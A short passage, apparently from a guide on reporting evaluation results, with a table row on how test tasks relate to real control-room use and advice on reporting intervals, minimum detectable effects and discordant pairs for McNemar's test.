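| Link to real use | Tasks written for the test, with no estimate of how often such actions arise in a control room |

When a comparison finds no difference, the developer should report the interval for the difference instead of the bound, along with the minimum detectable effect. For a paired test, the report should give the number of discordant pairs in each direction, because the two configurations' totals alone don't determine McNemar's p-value.
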